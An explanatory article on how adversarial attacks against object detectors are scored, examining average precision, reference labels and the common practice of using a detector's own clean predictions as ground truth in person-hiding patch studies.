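# Choosing ground truth when testing adversarial attacks on object detectors

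## How object detectors are scored, and where reference labels enter

An object detector is a computer-vision model that lists the objects in an image, with a rectangle around each and a class name such as "person" or "stop sign". Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and inspection systems use these models. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, or to something in front of the camera, that causes errors in the list. Researchers build these attacks to test how easily a detector fails and whether a defence helps.

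Measuring that requires reference labels, the boxes and classes that count as correct when someone scores the detector's output. Most papers call them "ground truth". They may be annotations, meaning boxes that people drew or checked, or they may come from a detector, often the one under attack. The choice affects the score because of how the score is calculated.

### From image to boxes

Each entry in a detector's output consists of a box (four numbers that fix its position and size), a class, and a confidence between 0 and 1. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a paper that introduced a family of attacks, describes how the detector YOLOv3 produces these entries. The model lays grids of several resolutions over the image and predicts several candidate boxes for each grid cell. Each candidate has an estimated probability that it contains any object, called the objectness score, and a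 probability for each class. The confidence is the objectness score times the highest class probability, and the detector drops candidates whose confidence is low.

Several boxes around the same object usually survive this cut, and non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box of a class, discards the others of that class that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next surviving box (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). Detectors built on transformers, such as DETR, learn to output the final boxes directly, without this step.

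The PASCAL VOC benchmark counts any remaining duplicates as false detections, so five boxes on one object give one correct detection and four false ones.

### Matching predictions to reference boxes

Most attack papers test on PASCAL VOC or COCO, two public collections of everyday photographs. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe the VOC benchmark as annotated images plus standard evaluation software. COCO also has its own scoring program.

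Both programs compare boxes by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a reference box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far right, they share 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The usual pass mark is 0.5, which is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size can shift sideways by a third of its width before it fails.

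Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin's scoring code for COCO (2015) does the matching greedily, one class at a time. It sorts the predictions by confidence. For each one in turn it looks for the reference box with the highest IoU among those still free, and accepts the match if the IoU reaches the threshold. Once a prediction has claimed a reference box, no later prediction can have it. Three counts follow:

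- A true positive is a prediction with a match.
- A false positive is a prediction without one, because it lies on nothing, sits too loosely, has the wrong class or duplicates an earlier box.
- A false negative is a reference box that no prediction claimed.

The fourth possible count, true negatives, would cover places where there is no object and the detector reports none. It isn't useful because an image has no definite number of such places, and *VATLD* (2020), a paper on traffic-light detection, notes that evaluations usually leave true negatives out. Their absence causes some confusion over the term "false positive rate". Nguyen and colleagues use the standard statistical definition, dividing false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives, while Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object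 Detection*, divide false positives by the total number of predictions.

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of reference boxes that the detector found, TP/(TP + FN). The denominator of recall is the number of reference boxes, so the choice of reference labels determines which objects can count as missed.

### Average precision, worked by hand

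A detector that reports more boxes tends to find more objects but also to make more mistakes. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number per class, the area under the curve of precision against recall as more predictions are included from the ranked list.

Suppose a street photograph has three reference boxes labelled "person", around a man at a crossing (A), a woman with an umbrella (B) and a small figure far down the road (C). The detector returns four "person" boxes, one of them around a life-size figure on an advertising poster. The IoU threshold is 0.5.

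| Rank | Confidence | Box lies on | IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | man (A) | 0.87 | true positive | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | poster | 0 | false positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.60 | woman (B) | 0.72 | true positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.30 | man (A) again | 0.55 | false positive | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Precision zigzags down the list, so the standard method smooths it first: at each level of recall it takes the best precision reached at that recall or any higher one. Up to a recall of 1/3 that is 1. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it is 2/3. Beyond 2/3 it is 0, since the detector never finds C. The area is

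AP = (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 0) = 5/9 ≈ 0.556.

Software packages differ slightly in the last step. The COCO code samples the curve at 101 evenly spaced recall values and gives an AP of 0.554 here. The early PASCAL VOC rule sampled 11 and would give 0.545. The IoU threshold matters far more. At 0.75, the woman's box fails, so only the first prediction counts as correct and AP drops to 0.333. COCO's headline figure averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which gives this detector 0.378.

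Winter and colleagues define mean average precision (mAP) as the mean of AP over all classes, usually with the IoU threshold at 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for the mean over classes at one threshold and "mAP" for the mean over several thresholds. Two papers can therefore use the same abbreviation for numbers as far apart as 0.556 and 0.378.

### What attacks do to the list

Attack papers sort attacks mainly by outcome. In a vanishing attack, the detector stops reporting objects that are there. In a mislabelling attack, it still boxes the object but gives it the wrong class, and in a fabrication attack, it reports objects that do not exist. Some attacks aim for any error, and a few shift the boxes or slow the detector.

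Attacks also differ in form. A patch attack changes only a small region, typically a visible rectangle that an attacker can print and stick on something. A whole-image perturbation alters pixels everywhere, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice.

In the street photograph, AP for "person" falls from 0.556 to 0.333 whether the woman's box vanishes or the detector calls her a dog. The false "dog" is also an error in the dog class, but it doesn't lower the mean AP in a test on this image alone, because the COCO code excludes from the mean any class with no reference box in the image set.

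The effect of fabricated detections on AP depends on their confidence rank. Ten invented people with confidences above 0.95 lower AP to 0.103. If the same ten have confidences below 0.60, AP stays at 0.556, because they rank after the last correct detection and so don't reduce precision at any recall level the detector reaches. A person looking at the screen would call both outputs badly broken.

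Real results also show that mAP does not distinguish between kinds of error. Chow and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector whose mAP on unattacked PASCAL VOC images was 83.43%. Their vanishing attack lowered it to 0.31%, their fabrication attack to 1.41%, and two versions of their mislabelling attack to 4.58% and 1.73%. The first two scores are both near zero, even though the vanishing attack destroys recall and the fabrication attack destroys precision by flooding the output with confident false boxes.

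Winter and colleagues add two measures for this reason. AP<sub>loc</sub> is AP with all classes merged into one, so it measures whether the detector found an object, regardless of the label. The classification success ratio is the share of reference objects that the detector found and labelled correctly. In the street photograph, labelling the woman a dog leaves AP<sub>loc</sub> at 0.556 but halves the success ratio from 2/3 to 1/3. If the detector misses her entirely, both fall. When Winter and colleagues ran EBAD, a mislabelling attack, against YOLOv3, the success ratio fell by 51.0% and AP<sub>loc</sub> by only 19.5%. Both measures still depend on reference boxes, so they separate the two kinds of error but don't determine which reference boxes to use.

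### A set of boxes is a set of choices

Attacks are easier to score in image classification, where much of the research on adversarial attacks began. One image usually has one label, and the attack either changes the model's answer to a wrong one or fails. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) accordingly gives one main measure for classifiers, the share of adversarial images that the model misclassifies. For detectors it lists four: the drop in mAP, the fall in correct detections, the rise in false detections, and the share of objects that disappear.

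A detector's reference is also a set of objects rather than the single, possibly wrong, label used to score a classifier. Someone has to decide which objects belong in the set, how tightly each box should fit, and when the set is complete. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of 7.7 labelled objects per image in its dataset, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC, so annotators have to make these decisions repeatedly for each image.

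"Microsoft COCO: Common Objects in Context" shows that many of the decisions behind the dataset's labels are conventions, and another careful team could reasonably have set different limits at nearly every step. The dataset's 91 categories cover countable "things" and leave out "stuff" such as sky and grass. Eight paid workers looked at each image, and a category went forward if any of them reported it, with later stages meant to catch mistakes. Workers then marked individual objects, each marking at most ten of a category per image. One worker traced each outline, and three to five others judged whether it fitted.

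The scoring rules then exclude some of the annotated objects. PASCAL VOC excludes those that its annotators marked as "difficult", according to the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018). The COCO code leaves out of the score any prediction that matches a region flagged as a crowd.

How much can such choices move a score? In the street photograph, the four predictions can stay exactly as they are:

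| Change to the reference labels | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.556 |
| The figure on the poster counts as a person | 0.750 |
| The annotator includes the umbrella in the woman's box, and IoU falls below 0.5 | 0.333 |
| The annotator leaves out the distant figure | 0.833 |

A single photograph exaggerates the effect because each box is a third of the test. Over thousands of images, many such decisions average out unless they all bias the score in the same direction. For example, leaving out every object that the detector misses would consistently bias the score.

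### Where boxes enter an attack evaluation

Scoring uses reference labels, and an attack experiment also uses boxes at three earlier points. A researcher can take them from a different source each time.

Researchers use reference labels when they select images. An attack that hides people from a detector needs pictures with people in them, and either the annotations or a detector can identify those pictures. Some attacks leave little choice but to use the detector. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) points out that existing targeted attacks relabel an object the detector has already found, so they cannot start on an image where it finds none.

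In patch attacks, boxes also determine where the patch goes and often how large it is. T-SEA, a vanishing attack that Winter and colleagues describe, runs a detector to locate the target objects and puts a patch at the centre of each one it finds. An object the detector misses gets no patch, even if it is annotated.

Reference labels can also enter through the attack's loss, the quantity that the attacker's optimisation raises or lowers by adjusting the pixels. The textbook formula measures the error against the true label. Chow and colleagues instead build their targets from the detector's own output on the clean image. For fabrication, they push the detector away from that output. For mislabelling, they keep its boxes, swap in wrong classes and push the detector towards the relabelled boxes. Their vanishing attack needs no boxes in the loss, because its target is an empty list.

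The last step is scoring. Chow and colleagues report clean scores of 83.43% on PASCAL VOC and 54.89% on COCO for the same YOLOv3 design. The reference cannot have been the detector's own clean output, because a detector scored against its own output would get 100%. They used the detector's boxes to build the attack and other labels to score it. Many other studies use the detector's boxes for both.

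## Using the detector's own clean predictions as ground truth

Self-referenced scoring uses a detector's output on clean images as the ground truth for scoring its output under attack. Most papers that use it are about patches meant to hide people from person detectors, and their usual test set is INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset with 614 training images and 288 test images.

### The procedure

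The evaluation has five steps:

1. Run the detector on the clean test images and remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression.
2. Keep the "person" boxes whose confidence exceeds a set value, the reference threshold, which is often 0.5. These boxes become the reference labels.
3. Place the patch on each kept box, at a fixed position and at a size proportional to the box.
4. Run the same detector on the patched images.
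5. Match the new predictions to the kept boxes, usually at an IoU of 0.5, and calculate AP or recall.

Nobody consults annotations at any step. Without a patch, the detector would simply repeat its first output, so the clean baseline is 100%.

With a reference threshold of 0.5, the reference labels in the street photograph from the previous section are the man, the poster and the woman. The distant figure is not labeled, so it gets no patch. The poster gets a patch, and if the detector then stops reporting it, the attack gets credit for hiding a person. Lowering the reference threshold to 0.25 would add the second box around the man as a fourth "person" with its own patch.

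### How the practice spread

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) set the pattern for this approach. It describes a printed square, about 40 cm on each side, that hides the person holding it from the detector YOLOv2. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people vary in clothing, pose and size, so the patch had to work on many different images. The researchers located the people in the INRIA photographs by running YOLOv2 over them, and they also used YOLOv2's detections on the clean images as ground truth when they tested the patch. The clean curve in their results is perfect because, as they explain, "running the same detector over the dataset we get a perfect result".

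The most effective patch tested lowers the objectness score, and it cut recall from 100% to 26.46%. A patch that lowers only the class probability cut recall to 77.58%, and one that lowers the product of the two cut it to 39.31%.

These recall figures apply at a confidence threshold of 0.4, and the labels probably influenced that choice too. Thys and colleagues chose the threshold where a diagonal drawn across the clean precision-recall plot meets the curve, a common way to balance missed objects against false alarms. That point normally depends on the detector's mistakes, but a self-referenced clean curve contains none, so the diagonal meets it in the top right corner, at the confidence of the weakest reference box. The value 0.4 therefore probably reflects the cut-off used to make the labels.

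Other groups adopted the method. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) made patches that look like ordinary pictures of dogs and other subjects. They say they follow the settings of Thys and colleagues, so that "the mAP of detectors will be 100% if there is no adversarial patch". In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a repeating pattern for whole garments. They kept the boxes predicted on clean images with a confidence above 0.5 and reported a clean AP of 1.000 because "we used the detector's prediction on the original images as the ground truth".

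In the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues wrote in *T-SEA* that they "regard the detector's predictions of the clean data as the ground truth", citing Thys and colleagues and the work on naturalistic patches as precedent. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a patch that still works when something covers part of it. They also kept boxes above 0.5 and noted that the clean AP "is set to approximately 1.0".

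By 2025 the practice was conventional enough for a paper to state it as part of the problem definition. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), Cao, Zhang and colleagues write that in attacks on detectors the set of clean predictions "is regarded as the ground truth", citing the naturalistic patches and T-SEA. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) gives an expected clean AP of 100% because the labels "are extracted from the victim model's predictions", where the victim is the detector under attack.

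*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) uses a simpler version that doesn't match boxes. It counts the detections above a confidence of 0.5 on the clean images and on the patched images, then divides the drop in detections by the clean count.

The old figures are also still cited. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists the YOLOv2 result of Thys and colleagues in a table of published attacks as a fall in AP from 100% to 25.5%. The same table lists DPatch, an early patch attack, as a fall in mAP from 65.70% to 0.00% on PASCAL VOC. A clean score of 65.70% cannot come from self-referenced labels, so the two rows use different kinds of baseline and their percentage-point drops are not comparable.

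Most of these papers justify the practice by citing an earlier paper that did the same. That could be a decent reason if it made results comparable across papers. The patch of Thys and colleagues can be used to check this, because the later papers compare their attacks with it. Every score below is for YOLOv2 on the INRIA test set, with the detector's own clean predictions as labels, and 100% means the patch had no effect.

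| Source of the score | YOLOv2 under the patch of Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 26.46% (recall) |
| Hu, Kung and colleagues | 2.13% |
| Hu, Huang and colleagues | 35.2% |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | 5.66% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 18.55%, or 32.87% with random rotation, noise and lighting changes |

Some of the groups copied the published pattern, and others may have trained a new one with the published code. This difference explains little of the spread in the one case where someone measured it. Hu, Huang and colleagues got 35.2% with the copied pattern and 37.8% with one they reproduced. Patch size, position and random transformations probably matter more. The scores are not comparable between papers even though the papers share a labelling convention, so a new attack that reaches 10% in one of these set-ups might be weaker than one that reaches 30% in another.

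### Reasons for the practice

The papers give or imply three reasons that don't depend on precedent.

#### Footage without annotations

Thys and colleagues note that when the detector's own boxes serve as ground truth, "we are not limited to annotated datasets". An attacker could film the building they want to enter, let the detector find the people in the footage, and train a patch for that scene. The researchers expected this patch to work better than one trained on general photographs.

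This is a good reason to use the detector's boxes in training, but a much weaker reason to score with them, because the standard test sets already have annotations. These sets include INRIA, COCO, KITTI and nuScenes, the last two of which are among the driving datasets on which Cao and colleagues test their patches. Annotating a small new test set is also feasible. Hu, Huang and colleagues labelled 192 video frames by hand for each garment in their filmed tests.

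Annotations can also include objects that are awkward for patch attacks. Thys and colleagues avoided COCO partly because its annotators label a lone hand as a person, and a hand has no consistent place for a patch. But a researcher can leave out such cases with a rule about size or visibility that doesn't involve the detector's output. For two of their detectors, Hu, Huang and colleagues dropped training boxes that cover less than 0.16% of the image, or about 14 × 35 pixels in a 640 × 480 photograph. The same rule would work on annotated boxes.

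#### Boxes of different tightness

One detector may draw its boxes close around the body while another leaves a margin. Hu, Kung and colleagues mention this as a problem for fair comparison. It affects scores because a detector whose clean boxes already fit the annotations loosely is closer to failing the IoU test, so a small shift can make it fail.

Suppose the detector's clean box is the same size as the annotated box but sits 10% of its width too far right, giving an IoU of 0.82. If an attack moves the box another 25% to the right, its IoU is 0.48 with the annotation, a miss, but 0.60 with the clean box, a hit. If the attack instead moves the clean box 40% to the left, its IoU is 0.54 with the annotation but only 0.43 with the clean box. Self-referenced scoring then counts the person as hidden even though the detector still boxes them acceptably.

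So tightness is a reason to adjust the coordinates of the reference boxes, but not to let the detector decide which people the ground truth includes. Hu, Kung and colleagues describe both procedures. In the description of their datasets, they replace each annotated box with the detector's clean output that overlaps it most. In the description of their main evaluation, they use all of the detector's clean boxes as ground truth.

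The street photograph shows how much the two can differ. Replacing annotated boxes with the detector's own removes the poster from the reference labels, since no annotation corresponds to it. The distant figure is a problem because the detector produced no box for it, and the researchers do not explain how they handle such people.

| Reference labels at IoU 0.5 | People on the list | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|
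| Annotations | man, woman, distant figure | 0.556 |
| Annotated boxes replaced where possible, distant figure kept | man, woman, distant figure | 0.556 |
| Annotated boxes replaced, distant figure dropped | man, woman | 0.833 |
| All the detector's clean boxes above 0.5 | man, poster, woman | 1.000 |

The main results of Hu, Kung and colleagues most likely come from full self-reference, because only that guarantees the 100% they state for their main evaluation. The replacement procedure would give 100% only if people the detector missed were dropped from the ground truth and no false detection ranked above a correct one. It would, however, have dealt with differences in how tightly boxes fit and left the choice of people to the annotators.

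#### The alarms that disappear

Thys and colleagues also say their recall figure answers a practical question: "How many of the alarms generated by a surveillance system are circumvented". This is the best of the three reasons, because an operator sees the alarms an installed system raises and may reasonably want to know what share of them a patch would suppress.

AP is a poor measure for that question, though. An installed system has one confidence threshold, while AP combines results over the whole ranked list. An alarm also goes off wherever the box is, even if its IoU with the old box is below 0.5. Cao and colleagues make a similar argument about cars, using patches that break the single box around a pedestrian into several smaller ones, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5. The mAP falls almost to zero, but a car would still detect something it should brake for.

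The count in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* is closer to what the operator wants. If a detector reports 200 people on the clean images and 50 on the patched ones, the success rate is 75%. But new false detections offset people the detector no longer finds. If 10 of those 50 boxes lie on empty pavement, the patch removed 160 of the original 200 detections, or 80%.

The question about alarms also differs from what a building's owner would ask, which is how likely an intruder with a patch is to get past the camera. That calculation includes intruders the detector would have missed anyway and excludes false alarms triggered by posters, so it requires annotations or some other record of who was really in the picture.

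### The same boxes decide who wears a patch

Replacing the reference labels at the scoring step does not remove the detector's influence, because its boxes usually determine the test images as well.

#### Placement

Huang, Chen and colleagues follow the typical approach of putting the patch on each person the detector finds, and they rerun the detector on every batch of training images. Thys and colleagues place patches in generally the same way, on the test images too. Hu, Kung and colleagues use the detector to locate people, then put the patch on each person's clothing area.

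People the detector misses get no patch, so changing only the scoring labels can make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose a test set contains 100 annotated people. The detector finds 80 of them above the reference threshold and another 12 at lower confidence, and it misses 8 completely. The researcher patches the 80, and the patch hides all of them. Self-referenced recall drops from 100% to 0%. If the researcher still patches only the 80 but scores against the annotations, AP falls from 92% to 12%, assuming no false detections and a scoring program that includes low-confidence boxes. Even a perfect attack could not push AP below 12%, because the remaining detections are of people who never wore the patch. The 8 people the detector missed count as misses both before and after the attack, and the researcher cannot tell from this test how the patch would affect them in a slightly different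 picture.

Patch placement can go wrong even within a single paper if training and scoring use different confidence thresholds. For two of their detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, Hu, Huang and colleagues trained with boxes above a confidence of 0.75 but scored against clean boxes above 0.5. They attached test patches "the same way" as in training, but don't specify whether that included the 0.75 threshold. If it did, people detected at confidences between 0.5 and 0.75 counted in the score without wearing a patch, which made the attack look weaker than it was.

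#### Patch size

A patch that scales with the box is larger on a detector that draws larger boxes. Hu, Kung and colleagues measured how strongly size matters by testing patches of several scales on YOLOv4tiny:

| Patch scale | AP under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.64% |
| 0.25 | 5.92% |
| 0.20 | 17.27% |
| 0.15 | 36.82% |
| 0.10 | 74.60% |
| 0.05 | 95.04% |

As scale falls from 0.20 to 0.15, AP rises by almost 4 points for each 0.01. If scale means the length of the patch relative to the box, a detector whose boxes are 5% smaller in each direction would get patches equivalent to a scale of 0.19 instead of 0.20. The smaller patches alone could raise its score by about 4 points. So using each detector's own boxes corrects for box tightness in scoring, but can make the comparison unfair by changing the patch size.

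#### Which images are in the test

Cao and colleagues tested 11 detectors on nine datasets, using only images in which YOLOv3 found at least one person. This excluded none of INRIA's 288 test images. The driving datasets contain many images without people, so they needed some filter, but the researchers could have used annotations instead. If YOLOv3 missed a faint pedestrian who was the only person in an image, that image was excluded from the tests of all the other detectors, including those that would have found the pedestrian. For their own success measure, the researchers also drop any image in which the detector outputs no person.

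This affects which images a dataset's name refers to. Three of the papers test on pictures of people from COCO. Cheng and colleagues use 2,693 images, Huang, Chen and colleagues use 1,684, and Cao and colleagues use 475. Filtering by a detector probably isn't the only reason these numbers differ, but the papers' "COCO" results come from quite different sets of pictures.

#### The loss

Many person-hiding attacks compute their loss without reference boxes. Thys and colleagues lower the highest objectness score in the image, and Huang, Chen and colleagues lower the average confidence, so the detector's boxes affect training only by determining where the patch is placed.

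Cao and colleagues include IoU with a clean prediction directly in the loss. They use the box of the largest person in the detector's clean output, since in a driving scene that person is probably the nearest. For each of the ten most confident predictions on the patched image, they multiply objectness, class probability and IoU with that box, then train the patch to lower the largest product. Cheng and colleagues use IoU with the ground truth to choose a prediction, then lower its objectness.

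An attacker can reasonably optimise against the detector's clean predictions, since there is no need to hide people the detector doesn't see. But if the score uses the same boxes as the loss, it measures how well the optimisation reached its own target. Annotations would provide an independent check on whether the people have disappeared from the detector's output.

#### Attacks and tests that use annotations

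Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, avoided the detector's boxes altogether. Their patch doesn't have to touch the objects it hides. They placed it at random positions in COCO images, so they needed no boxes for placement, and they changed its pixels to increase YOLOv3's ordinary training loss, which compares the detector's output with the true labels. In symbols, one step is

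δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇<sub>δ</sub> J(h(A(δ, x, t)), y)))

where δ is the patch, A pastes it into image x after a random transformation t, h is the detector, y is the set of true labels, J is the loss and α is the step size. Clipping keeps the colours within the valid range. The loss grows most when the detector fails to predict the labelled objects, so the patch learns to suppress them.

YOLOv3 scored 55.4% mAP on clean images and 13.8% with the patch. The clean score reflects the detector's normal errors. The method shows that a vanishing attack doesn't need self-referenced boxes at any stage, but random placement works only for patches that affect objects they don't cover. A T-shirt patch has to go on a person, so someone has to specify where the people are.

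Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, use annotations to place the patches. They test YOLOv10 on COCO and centre each patch on an annotated person, making its side half the length of the box's shorter side. The detector's clean AP for "person" is 0.59, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A fixed random seed keeps the patch positions the same in every run, so images from two evaluations differ only in the content of the patch. If each detector's own clean predictions determined the placement, two detectors would be tested with patches on different people.

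Annotated placement has its own drawbacks. A person 12 pixels wide gets a patch 6 pixels wide, which is too small to show much of a pattern, and patches on people whom the detector misses anyway can't lower its recall. Bayer and colleagues also patch each person with a probability of only one half, and add patches at random places half of the time, so their AP under attack includes many people without a patch. Readers need to account for this when comparing it with a test that patches everyone. But researchers can state and change these design choices, and none of them depends on a particular detector's predictions.

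### Whose boxes in a transfer test

In a transfer test, the researcher builds the attack on one detector, the surrogate, and tries it on another, the victim. "The detector's own predictions" could then mean the surrogate's or the victim's.

Most of the papers score each victim detector against its own clean boxes. Hu, Kung and colleagues write that they take the clean boxes "of each detector". A patch they trained on YOLOv4tiny lowered that detector's score from 100% to 8.67% and Faster R-CNN's from 100% to 59.97%. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches* lists a clean score of 100 for all eight of its victims, which is possible only if each is scored against its own boxes. Huang, Chen and colleagues report a clean mAP of 1 without naming the detector that supplied the labels, which is also consistent with using the victim's boxes. Cheng and colleagues do not say where the labels for their transfer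 table came from. Hu, Huang and colleagues used hand-drawn labels on filmed frames for their transfer study.

The papers are generally less clear about whose boxes determine the position of the patch in these tests, and it matters how that choice is combined with the choice of ground truth. Suppose that in the street photograph the surrogate detects the man, the poster and the woman, while the victim detects the man, the woman and the distant figure. Suppose also that the patch hides anything it is placed on.

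| Source of reference labels | Victim's clean recall | Recall with patches on the surrogate's boxes | Recall with patches on the victim's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Victim | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the surrogate's clean predictions serve as labels, the victim is counted as missing the poster even before the attack. A reader who assumes a clean score of 100% would mistake this disagreement between the two detectors for an effect of the attack. If the victim's predictions serve as labels but the surrogate's determine where the patches go, a perfect patch appears to fail a third of the time because one person never received it.

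Using the victim's boxes both to place patches and to score detections gives a consistent scale from 100% down to 0%, but each victim then has its own list of people and its own set of patched images. The victim's output also determines where each patch goes and how large it is, even though the attacker in a transfer attack has no access to the victim. Placing patches on annotated people is closer to practice, where someone wears the same printed shirt whichever detector is running.

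## What a clean score of 100% measures and what it hides

A detector scored against its own clean output gets an AP of 1 at every IoU threshold, even if that output is wrong, so the 100% doesn't measure the detector's accuracy. It confirms only that the reference run and the scoring run used matching settings. A drop under attack measures how far the output moved from the clean output.

### Why clean AP equals 1

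If we rank the detector's clean predictions for one class by confidence over the whole test set, and call them p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the K predictions that exceed the reference threshold come first. Those same K boxes become the reference labels.

Greedy matching then goes down the ranking as follows:

1. p<sub>1</sub> has an IoU of 1 with its own copy among the reference labels and a lower IoU with every other box, so it claims its copy.
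2. p<sub>2</sub> finds its own copy still free, because p<sub>1</sub> took a different box, and claims it. The same argument applies to every prediction down to p<sub>K</sub>. (If two boxes coincide exactly, they may swap copies, but the counts stay the same.)
3. After K predictions there are K true positives and no false positives. Precision has been 1 all the way, and recall has reached K/K = 1.
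4. The remaining predictions find no free reference box and count as false positives. They lower precision only at the end of the list, where recall is already 1.

Step 4 does not lower AP because AP uses the smoothed curve. Precision was 1 when recall reached 1, so the smoothed precision is 1 at every level of recall, and AP is also 1. This holds at any IoU threshold, since an IoU of 1 passes them all. The software library EasyCV, which contains an adapted copy of the COCO program, lowers a threshold of exactly 1 to 1 − 10<sup>−10</sup>, which leaves room for rounding errors.

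In the street photograph, with a reference threshold of 0.5, the boxes around the man, the poster and the woman match themselves. The second box around the man has confidence 0.30, so it ranks fourth, after the three matches. Precision over all four boxes is 3/4, but AP is still 1.

Self-referenced scoring gives a detector 100% on clean images even when its score against a dataset's annotations is much lower. *Seeing without Looking* (Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar, 2019) reports that Cascade R-CNN, a strong detector, gets an AP of 42.1% against COCO's annotations, averaged over ten IoU thresholds. Keeping its boxes and classes but using the annotations to assign nearly ideal confidences, with the tightest correct boxes first and the false ones last, raises AP to 55.8%. Most of the remaining 44 points come from objects for which the detector has no sufficiently tight box, so no reordering could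 recover them.

### When the clean score falls short of 1

The proof assumes that the scoring run returns the same boxes, in the same order, as the run that supplied the reference labels. Several common mismatches between the two runs break this assumption.

One cause of a clean score below 100% is a scoring threshold above the reference threshold. If boxes above 0.5 enter the reference labels but the scoring script discards everything below 0.7, the boxes in between count as misses before any attack. If a tenth of the reference boxes lie between the two thresholds, recall stops at 0.9 and clean AP is about 0.9. A scoring threshold below the reference threshold doesn't lower clean AP, because the extra boxes rank below all the reference boxes.

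Non-maximum suppression has to match as well. Looser suppression in the scoring run lets duplicates through, and a confident duplicate can rank ahead of a genuine match. Stricter suppression may delete reference boxes. The street photograph shows the size of such effects on a very small test set:

| Change to the self-referenced test | Clean AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| The scoring script discards boxes below 0.7, so the woman's box is missing | 0.667 |
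| Looser suppression leaves a duplicate box around the man at confidence 0.70 | 0.917 |
| A reviewer deletes the poster from the reference labels | 0.833 |

Resizing an image can move the boxes a detector predicts. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023), another paper that scores each detector against its own clean boxes, resizes the INRIA images to 416 × 416 pixels. Other groups pad the images to a square first, which keeps people's proportions. A researcher who took reference boxes from one version and scored on the other would find some boxes slightly displaced, even after converting the coordinates.

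The effect of a box mismatch on the score depends on the IoU threshold and the size of the object. A sideways shift of 4 pixels gives a box 100 pixels wide an IoU of 0.92, so it passes nine of COCO's ten thresholds and fails only 0.95. With the same shift, a box 20 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.67 and passes four. Both pass at 0.5, so a clean score of 100% at that threshold can hide a mismatch that would lower the ten-threshold average.

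By default, the COCO scoring code counts at most 100 detections per class in an image, so in a crowd with 120 reference people, at least 20 must go unmatched. It also reports a recall figure that counts only the most confident detection in each image. That figure is 1/3 for the street photograph, even though AP is 1.

The reference threshold must also be the same for all images, because the program matches boxes within each image but ranks them across the whole test set. If a researcher keeps only the largest person in each image, a confident box left out of the reference in one image can outrank a weaker reference box in another, which lowers AP.

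In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) deliberately used reference boxes that differed from the detector's clean output. They ran YOLOv7 on the INRIA images, then removed false detections and heavily obscured people by hand. The clean mAP was 0.73 at an IoU of 0.5 and 0.71 averaged over the ten IoU thresholds. Most of the shortfall from 1 probably comes from the deleted boxes, which the detector still predicts and which now count as false positives.

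The two clean scores are close because the remaining labels are the detector's own boxes and fit almost perfectly. Trained patches lowered both scores, to 0.46 and 0.35, and widened the gap between them from 0.02 to 0.11. The patches evidently removed some boxes and shifted the rest. The manual review consisted only of deleting boxes, so the clean score reflects YOLOv7's false alarms but not the people it missed.

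### Change and error

A fall from 100% shows that the output changed, but not that it became wrong. Work on classifiers defines changed outputs and wrong outputs separately.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares three definitions of a successful attack. Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, h is the classifier's answer and c is the correct answer. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for a detector.

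| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Reference labels for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | The detector's own clean output |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Annotations of the clean image |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Annotations of the attacked image |

The three definitions agree if the classifier was right to begin with and the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. Otherwise, they can give very different results.

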